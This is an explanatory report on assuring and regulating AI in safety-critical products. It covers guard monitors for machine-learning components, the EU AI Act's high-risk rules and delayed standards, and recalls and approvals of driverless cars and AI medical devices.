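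The two regulators also have different worries about the joint standard. EASA fears that it will arrive too late to support European rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process at the expense of the trained model. The FAA wants measurements of the model itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. This objection is serious. Engineers trust a good process for conventional software because it prevents mistakes and exposes those that remain, but Adelard doubts that good practice can do the same for most machine-learning models, even once engineers agree on what it is. Measurements of the finished model have the same limits as any test, though, so a convincing approval will probably need evidence about both the process and the model.

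### The British nuclear regulator's position

Operators of nuclear sites in Britain must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but can choose how. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) thinks this goal-setting approach suits AI. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes ONR's work with nuclear companies and other regulators on two proposed uses of AI to interpret images. The group found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing regulation, though ONR says these findings are not a formal regulatory position.

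A regime that prescribes no particular method does not exclude AI, but the operator still has to produce a convincing safety case. Adelard's report to ONR shows how hard that could be. Britain's nuclear industry justifies safety-related computer systems with evidence that the developers followed excellent practice and with a thorough independent assessment. Adelard finds that both are weaker for AI, because developers have little settled practice to follow and assessors can often do little with a trained model except test it. It suggests starting with AI that has no safety role, and considers it infeasible in most cases to justify models that continue to learn in service.

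Adelard describes three arguments an operator might make for an AI component that matters to safety: no output from the AI can cause harm, something else will prevent the harm, or the AI removes more risk than it adds. A physical stop that keeps a valve within a safe range would support the first argument. However, the operator would also have to show that AI controls the valve better than a conventional system, since even random outputs would be safe within those limits.

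### Guarding the AI with a simpler system

Most engineering proposals rely on a component separate from the AI to prevent harm. The AI does the complicated job, and a simple conventional monitor checks its output and overrides it when necessary. Engineers assign the demanding safety integrity level (SIL) to the monitor, which they can specify, trace and test by the usual methods.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the most developed case for this design. They distinguish the trustworthiness perspective, which relies on the AI itself after careful training and testing, from their own dependability perspective, which trusts the AI as little as possible and surrounds it with guards. They favour guards because they consider it currently infeasible to understand a machine-learning model well enough to rule out faults. Since before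 modern AI, engineers have used similar designs to include commercial software of unknown quality in critical systems.

If an AI component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors, a dangerous error gets through only once in a million hours. This assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the AI does, and that the system has a safe state to go to. A boiler can shut off its burner, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot simply stop. Adelard warns that handing control to a person helps only if that person can spot the problem and act in time.

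Some monitors check that conditions are within the range the developers intended, which is easy for a temperature but hard for a video image. Others use the model's own measure of confidence, but Adelard cautions against treating such figures as probabilities or using them to calculate reliability. The most direct kind checks the AI's output against fixed limits. Tight limits make this check easier but reduce the benefit of using AI.

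### An example: estimating a battery's charge

Skoglund and colleagues worked through this design for an electric car. A car cannot directly measure how much charge its battery holds. Conventional software estimates it from the charge that flows in and out, the battery's voltage and models of its chemistry. Skoglund and colleagues examined a neural network that another team had trained to estimate the charge from the preceding 300 readings of voltage, current and temperature. If the network underestimates the charge, the car may keep charging a full battery, which can overheat and, at worst, go into thermal runaway, a self-sustaining reaction that can start a fire.

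In a design by Skoglund and colleagues, a neural network estimates a battery's charge, and a conventional monitor reads the voltage and temperature and can block that estimate. For example, the monitor could stop charging when any cell reaches 4.2 volts, a common limit for lithium-ion cells, whatever the network's estimate. Engineers can write and test that rule without knowing the battery's true charge. ISO 26262 applies to the monitor and ISO/PAS 8800 to the network. Skoglund and colleagues did not need ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors such as cameras.

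The researchers then tested how the network responds to faulty inputs. In each reading, which the computer scales to lie between 0 and 1 and stores as 64 binary digits, they fixed one digit at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery. They then compared the resulting estimates with the original ones. With one of the leading digits stuck at 1, a reading of 0.4 becomes 1.6, while a fault in the last few digits changes almost nothing. Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors in the estimate, and faults in the temperature readings the smallest. Yet when digits stuck at 0, the temperature data was the most distorted of the three, so engineers could not have predicted the errors from the damage to the inputs alone.

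A simple range check would catch some of these faults, such as a reading of 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. But digits that stick at 0 can shrink a reading almost to zero, which is still within the range, so the monitor would need to compare it with earlier readings or other sensors. If the monitor and the network share a voltage sensor, one fault could give both a wrong reading, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Giving the monitor its own sensor would reduce this risk.

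The experiments show that the network needs protection, but they don't show that the monitor would provide it, because Skoglund and colleagues left testing the monitor for later work. Their data also covered only discharging, although the most serious hazard arises during charging.

### When nobody can define unsafe output

The battery monitor is feasible because engineers can define the danger in terms of voltage and temperature, but it would not catch every error. If the network estimated 40% charge when the battery held 15%, the voltage and temperature could both be normal, and the driver might run out of power on a motorway.

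Errors in recognising pedestrians are much harder to guard against. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor on a simulated car. Once the car's AI had classified something within 30 metres as a pedestrian, the monitor checked that the AI's confidence stayed above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the AI failed without warning in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. This cut undetected failures roughly fifteenfold, which is comparable to the reduction SIL 1 requires. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, but with so few drives the true rate could be as high as 3.6%, and a false alarm might make the car brake unnecessarily.

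In both missed cases, the AI had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose adding a rule that the AI must never classify a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has a record of which objects are pedestrians. Checking it on a real road would require a monitor that can correctly identify pedestrians, and such a monitor could replace the AI.

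Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards for perception may need AI too, so both of their perspectives have a place. They suggest using a different kind of AI for the guard and guarding that with something simpler. How much this helps depends on whether the two AI systems make different mistakes. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that their errors overlapped substantially, even between models from different companies.

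Checking is easier when there is time to do it before anyone uses the output. Tan had an AI write a program that generates the shape of part of an aircraft wing, and conventional software ran 23 checks on the result. An AI that fails often can still be useful here, because a design rejected before use harms nobody. But Tan warns that a checker can only show that a design meets the formal conditions engineers have written, which may leave out part of what they need.

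In a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply their argument to general-purpose language models. They call the attempt to align opaque models an "intractable problem" and urge engineers to build safe systems around the models. But they concede that correctness is hard to specify and check for many of the office tasks people give these models. A monitor can stop a model from deleting files or spending more than £100, but it has no comparable limit to apply to plausible but mistaken medical advice.

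## How does the EU apply product-safety law to AI?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will require many companies to show that their machine-learning systems are safe enough, although engineers have not agreed on how to do this. The Act applies the EU's method for regulating boilers, lifts and toys to AI that could injure people. It uses the same method for AI that could treat people unfairly, for example by rejecting their job applications, which is a much less familiar use of product-safety law.

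### From the law to the CE mark

The method dates from 1985. The European Commission described it in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. As with boilers, the law sets only general requirements, and harmonised standards fill in the details. Experts at recognised private standards bodies draft these standards by consensus. The Commission checks each finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard benefits from the presumption of conformity only after this citation. If the European Parliament or a member state later objects to the standard, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

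The remaining steps, from conformity assessment and the CE mark to market surveillance, are much the same for a company that sells AI as for a boiler manufacturer.

### Which AI systems are high-risk

The AI Act reserves this procedure for "high-risk" systems. It bans a few uses of AI, requires providers of some other systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and leaves most AI unregulated. General-purpose models have their own rules.

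The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product such as a boiler, lift or medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. For example, a system that shuts off the burner of a large steam boiler would be a safety component, but one that adjusts the burner to save fuel would count only if a malfunction could endanger someone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, spelled out this distinction because the original definition risked covering too much. The change may exclude fewer systems than it appears to, since many programs that control a burner could overheat the boiler if they malfunctioned.

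An AI system can also be high-risk because of what people use it for. The Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. A company can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

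According to Mondaq, a legal news service, draft Commission guidelines state that a system is not high-risk under the list unless the purpose its maker declares matches a listed use. So a company that sells a chatbot for general office work does not come under the high-risk rules just because a recruiter pastes CVs into it. But a firm that turns the chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can become the tool's "provider", the Act's term for the company responsible for a system. The chatbot's original provider must then supply documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

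The rules on who assesses a system, and the dates from which they apply, differ by type:

| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit and most other listed uses | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or official substitutes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and boilers | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |
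| AI in machinery | Whoever machinery law requires | 2 August 2028, through machinery law |
| AI in cars, aircraft and trains | Whoever the law on that vehicle requires | When the EU adds AI requirements to that law |

Some product laws, such as toy law, let a manufacturer do its own assessment if it follows harmonised standards. Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that adding AI to such a product does not by itself make a notified body compulsory. However, to do its own assessment, the manufacturer must also follow harmonised standards, or official substitutes, that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements.

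### A hiring tool

Software that ranks job applications is high-risk because the EU AI Act lists that use. A company could claim an exemption for software that only converts CVs to a standard format, but not for software that builds and scores a profile of each applicant.

As the provider, the company must look for risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them. It must use relevant and sufficiently representative training data and check it for bias. If other data would not be enough for that check, the Act allows the company to process sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnicity, under strict safeguards. The software must keep logs, come with instructions and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A person must be able to oversee it and overrule its ranking. The company also needs a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing,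 testing and monitoring its products.

The company then assesses its own compliance. No notified body examines the software, even if the company has followed no harmonised standards. The company signs the declaration, adds a CE mark and registers the software in the EU database. An employer that uses the software must tell applicants about it and assign someone competent to oversee it.

After the sale, the provider must monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A national authority can investigate and order the provider to correct or withdraw the software. If the same corporate group makes both the software and the general-purpose model it uses, the Commission's AI Office usually does this instead of the national authority.

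### A medical device

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that examines photographs of the retina for signs of disease. EU medical-device law generally requires a notified body, which is an outside organization, to assess software that informs a diagnosis, so this software is high-risk under the AI Act too. Many of the Act's requirements are the same as for the hiring tool, but the notified body will check whether the manufacturer has met them.

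The notified body that already examines the device will check the Act's requirements in the same procedure, so the manufacturer does not need a separate assessment. The manufacturer can add the AI procedures to its existing quality management system, and the device carries one CE mark. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it can relax because medical-device law or another product law already gives equal protection.

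The notified body needs to understand AI as well as medicine. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices can start assessing AI if earlier checks have covered their independence, procedures and expertise, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A notified body must state in its application which kinds of AI it is competent to assess, such as generative AI or systems that process images.

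### Missed deadlines and a postponement

The Commission requested the AI standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The request went to two of the recognised standards bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The rules for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later.

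Regulation 2026/1744, which officials call the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for listed uses by 16 months and the rules for AI in products by 12 months. According to the Official Journal, the authoritative record, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council made its decision on 29 June, and the regulation was signed on 8 July. European Parliament Research instead gives 29 May as the adoption date. The regulation appeared in the Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for listed uses would have applied.

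The European Union says it postponed the rules mainly because the standards were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies that were supposed to run the system. It argues that applying the rules without them would have raised companies' costs too much.

Companies can comply without standards, but the lack of them causes more trouble for some companies than for others. The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own product either way, although without a standard it has to guess what an authority will accept as "appropriate" accuracy. A toymaker or a provider of biometric software could lose the option to assess its own product and have to find a notified body. These companies therefore had a stronger case for postponement than providers of hiring tools, but the EU postponed the rules for hiring tools for longer than the rules for toymakers.

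The rules will apply on the new dates even if the standards are not ready, including the rules for listed uses in December 2027. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" as a substitute, but the European Union lists these among the documents that were also late.

The postponement will also exempt more systems. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules' starting date. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. AI developers change their products often, so the exemption's effect will depend on which updates count as significant.

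### Machinery gets its own rules

Regulation 2026/1744 also changed how the EU regulates AI in machinery, such as an industrial robot that uses AI to avoid hitting workers. The original Act would have applied to this AI directly, alongside machinery law. To avoid the overlap, the EU moved machinery to the group that includes cars and aircraft, where each sector's own laws impose the requirements for AI.

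The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation that must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight, quality management and incident reporting, and provide a consistent level of protection. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to obtain the presumption of conformity.

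This lets a robot manufacturer deal with one main product law, but the Commission must now translate general AI requirements into machinery requirements. Nobody can yet tell whether the result will protect workers as well as the original Act would have.

### What the first standard covers

Only one of the standards, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. It describes a quality management system for AI providers. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of the month. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. Until then, a company could follow the standard, but doing so created no presumption of conformity.

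EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, including who is responsible for what, how the provider controls a system from design to retirement and which documents it keeps. It applies in every sector. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) points out that the standard also covers risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It does this by requiring the organisation to have procedures for them. It does not specify how accurate a hiring tool must be or how many retinal photographs are needed to test a medical device.

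A provider that follows EN 18286 can presume that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, but it still has to show that its product does. A boiler manufacturer with a comparable standard would know how to organise its inspections and records, but not how thick to make the plate. EN 18286 also doesn't help a toymaker avoid using a notified body, because that option depends on standards for the AI system itself.

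The Commission's request also covered risk management, data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. European Parliament Research reports that the standards for all of these were still in development as of October 2026. Standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of individual product laws are at an earlier stage, and Regulation 2026/1744 requires the Commission to request them. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It instead refers companies to a code of practice, which does not create a presumption of conformity.

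### Why the standards are late

One cause of the delay is that the EU requested standards before it had finalised the law. In 2023, the European Commission requested standards to support its own proposal for an AI law, as it later acknowledged in a revised request. The final Act appeared only in July 2024, so the experts spent their first 14 months working towards a text that legislators were still changing. The revised request, based on the final Act, followed in June 2025, two months after the original deadline. This explains much of the early delay, but less of the later delay.

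The standards bodies' procedures may also have delayed the AI standards. Experts have to reach consensus, and a draft normally goes through a public consultation and then a final vote. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let AI standards skip the final vote if the consultation went well. A year later the Commission had still cited only one standard, so slow voting was probably not the main cause.

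A deeper reason is that the EU requested standards for something that nobody yet had a settled way of doing. Standards committees are good at choosing between methods that engineers already use and writing them down. When American engineers produced their national boiler code in 1914, insurers had been inspecting boilers and writing specifications for nearly fifty years. AI engineers have no comparable experience. They still disagree about what evidence would be convincing, as the standards for machine learning in aircraft and industrial control have shown. The EU's committee also has to find answers that suit both hiring tools and medical devices.

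The order in which the standards are appearing gives this explanation some support. Quality management, the subject with the most existing practice, came first. The draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), includes comparisons with ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But the committee could not simply adopt an existing standard. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the AI Office found ISO/IEC 42001 not fully aligned with the Act. Organisations generally use such management standards to achieve their own objectives, whereas the Act is about risks to other people.

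However, standards for risk management and cybersecurity are also missing, even though engineers have decades of experience with both. Lack of practice could still be part of the reason, because that experience is mostly with injuries and computer break-ins, and it helps less with unfair decisions or inputs designed to mislead a model. The early request for standards and the very broad scope probably also caused delays.

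If lack of practice is the main cause, more time will help only if developers use it to find out which methods work. The committee could meet the new dates by writing standards that require a provider to choose suitable tests and record the results, without specifying which tests to use or what scores to reach. Such standards would give companies some legal certainty, but they would improve safety less than boiler standards do.

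### Can a technical standard protect fundamental rights?

The European Ombudsman says the Commission asked for standards that would reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to safety. Critics object that technical standards cannot settle questions about rights, because the answers depend on what is fair, and experts in testing software have no special authority to decide that.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men meet its requirements. A hiring tool that made no mistakes would shortlist 40 women and 60 men. A tool that shortlisted 50 of each would include at least ten women who do not meet the requirements and leave out at least ten men who do. The requirements themselves may also be unfair, for instance if they penalise people who have taken time off to care for children. A standard can specify how to measure the difference between the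 two groups, but statistics alone cannot determine which shortlist the employer should prefer.

The objection also has a legal side. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, relied on this ruling in a complaint to the Ombudsman, arguing that standards with legal effects on fundamental rights should come from an open and accountable process, and that the public should at least know whom the experts work for.

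The European Commission replied that it keeps control of the outcome because its officials attend the committee's meetings and it will cite only standards that satisfy the Act. But it also said that it may not interfere in the technical content of a standard that satisfies the Act. This leaves a gap in its control, because two standards could both meet a requirement to reduce bias and still set very different limits. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*). Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness in the process.

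Defenders of the method have some better replies. Ordinary safety standards involve value judgements too, since a limit on risk implies a view about how much money is worth spending to save a life. A standard can also leave the hardest choices to others. For example, it could require a provider to measure how its tool treats different groups and publish the results, while the courts still decide what counts as discrimination. The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act, so a rejected applicant can still sue under equality law. An authority can also act against an AI system that threatens people's rights even if the system meets all the Act's requirements, just as it can recall a dangerous boiler that complies with the rules.

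These replies work well for a standard that only specifies how to measure and report bias. They are weaker for one that sets a numerical limit, because companies would tend to treat the limit as the legal definition of fairness, and a court might give it weight. Leaving out the limit avoids this problem, but then the provider chooses its own limit. For a hiring tool, no notified body reviews that choice before the tool goes on sale, and a rejected applicant may not have the evidence to challenge it.

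## What have car and medical-device regulators found?

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet say how well they work. Regulators have more experience with cars and medical devices, which companies have sold with AI in them for years under laws written for ordinary machines. Regulators have found faults in these products and made companies respond. But several of the corrections to cars failed, and many approved medical devices have little published evidence that they help patients.

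### Approving a car that drives itself

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which were developed around parts such as brakes and airbags and include no driving test for software that replaces the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore regulates this software mainly after vehicles enter service. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or the more advanced kinds of driver assistance. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and fix it free of charge, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. States can also regulate driverless cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), for example, issues permits for testing them and for putting them into service.

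Europe approves each vehicle model before sale, a system called type approval, and many of its technical rules come from a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations. On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must have a safety management system and present a safety case. Documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) show that the rules, which will become UN Regulation 185, cover buses and lorries as well as cars. Under the treaty behind these regulations, a new regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of receiving notice, so Regulation 185 could not apply before the end of 2026.

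The forum also prepared a parallel text for countries that do not use type approval, such as the United States. The proposed text would require manufacturers to test a system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to keep monitoring it after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

Older rules needed changes too, because many were written for vehicles with drivers. A mandatory dashboard warning light, for instance, achieves nothing if nobody is in the driver's seat. By June 2026 expert groups had proposed 92 amendments to 88 UN regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The international motoring federation (FIA) welcomed the new regulations in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology". The new regulations have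 no track record yet, so most evidence about regulating driverless cars comes from the United States.

### Cruise and the missing part of the report

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled the car over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many minor crashes, but the software had failed to detect that a person was under the car.

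Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles in November and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a crash. Cruise estimated in its recall report that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about five million miles by then, so a road test of that length would probably have missed the fault.

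Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service, so nobody found out whether the corrected software worked.

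### Tesla and the inattentive driver

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's safeguards might not do enough to prevent misuse. The software could work as designed and still be dangerous, because drivers can easily stop paying attention when a system drives well most of the time.

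NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes. According to its closing report of April 2024, 211 of them were frontal collisions in which an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall by sending the cars an update with more prominent alerts and more checks on the driver.

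In the same month as the closing report, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. It knew of 20 crashes involving updated cars and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Twenty crashes among two million cars do not show that the update was useless. To tell how much it helped, investigators would need to know how many miles people drove with Autopilot on before and after the update, and Tesla holds that data.

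### Waymo and the faults that came back

Waymo runs the largest American robotaxi service. Its cars use the same software, so they share its faults. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart because the software mispredicted how the truck would move while it was being towed at an odd angle. Waymo updated the fleet's software and later filed a recall.

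The company has issued several more recalls since then:

| Date of report | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on before a school bus had finished loading or unloading | Software update | Cars continued to pass school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Tighter weather limits and new maps | Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall |
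| July 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Software update | Cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving for now | Waymo is still working on a fix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update | Too early to tell |

The school-bus fault came from a software update. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the company had designed its cars to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. An update in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Each feature was reasonable on its own, and the older one had not caused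 this fault before the update.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025. Engineers found the cause in October, and the whole fleet had new software by 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after finishing the update. Waymo could update every car because it owns them all, whereas an ordinary recall depends on owners taking their cars to a garage, which some never do.

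But the cars kept passing school buses. According to School Bus Fleet, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained of five violations after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that the software was in place. Waymo was still rolling out the update then, so some of those cars may have been running the old version. The old version cannot explain a violation on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus. Its software then prompted a remote human assistant to confirm whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while students were boarding.

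A car can pass a stopped school bus for more than one reason, so the update may have corrected the original fault without removing the hazard. Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop, so it isn't obvious that human supervision would solve the problem. Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully dealt with the problem.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in November 2026, a year after the update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays,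 and not every illegal pass leads to a citation.

The freeway problem followed a similar course. In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, some by passing between the cones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars either failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software and began returning them to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo says none of them caused a collision or an injury.

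Around the time of the last of these incidents, another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban restricts Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits until the company corrects the problem (KQED, 2026, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the country and filed the two November recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

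It is unclear whether the June update failed to correct the old fault or the autumn incidents had a different cause. Either way, software updates have been less dependable for Waymo than keeping its cars away from conditions they cannot handle. The company also restricted its cars in response to the flood problem, and NHTSA's acknowledgement of that recall lists tighter weather limits as an interim measure. These restrictions work because Waymo controls where each car goes, but they make the service less useful, so the company has a commercial reason to lift them as soon as it believes it has a fix.

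### Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

A company can have repeated recalls and still run cars that crash less often than human drivers do. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) measured Waymo's driverless cars against human drivers in the same cities. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with other vehicles in which someone reported an injury (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated (76% to 98%). Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied.

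The researchers worked for Waymo, and their result depends on the human baseline they chose. Police never hear about many human crashes, while a robotaxi operator must report almost all of its own. The researchers therefore raised the human figures, using an estimate that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. The adjustment makes little difference to the largest effects, and without it the 96% reduction would be about 94%.

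Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people in old cars without modern safety equipment. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which Waymo also took part in, partly answers this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. Neither comparison group was limited to sober, attentive drivers, who would be harder to beat.

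*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human-driven cars, so it doesn't need mileage figures. It covers every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, and its results on intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as Waymo's. But the mix cannot show how often cars crash, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

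The results of Kusano and colleagues also apply only to the conditions they studied. Their study compared driving on ordinary streets, using data up to January 2025. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public later that year, and the construction-zone incidents followed. The data also don't show whether Waymo's driverless cars are deadlier than human drivers. Showing that they are no deadlier would take 275 million miles without a death, and the cars had driven 200 million miles by February 2026.

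Still, the reductions in injuries are large and appear in both crash reports and insurance claims, so they are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where the company has operated longest. They are much weaker evidence about other companies' cars, which run different software.

Total harm can grow even as the rate of harm per mile falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that American autonomous vehicles had 9.4 incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Their mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so the number of incidents rose from roughly 540 to 1,000. If the additional miles replaced human driving, they may still have prevented crashes.

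Estimates of the rate differ widely. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports only 1.67 incidents per million miles, using a different database and an earlier period. It warns against comparing this with the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, because the database includes near misses that no human driver would report, and because the calculation divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

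### Clearing a medical device by comparison

Medical devices go through more checks before sale than cars do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer names a "predicate", a device already legally on the market, and shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of question about safety and effectiveness and the evidence shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

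A device without a suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device. Once the device is authorised, other companies can use it as a predicate. In 2018 the FDA used this route to authorise IDx-DR, the software that looks for diabetic eye disease. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System*, tested the software on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. It detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

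Comparing a new medical device with an earlier one, called its predicate, saves manufacturers from repeating research on well-understood products. But the predicate may have had a predicate of its own, so many small differences can separate a new device from the last one that was thoroughly tested. Showing that the two devices are equivalent also provides little evidence about whether the earlier one helped patients.

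The FDA's public list included more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by July 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Most do one narrow task, such as flagging a possible stroke on a scan so that a specialist looks at it sooner.

### Approving updates in advance

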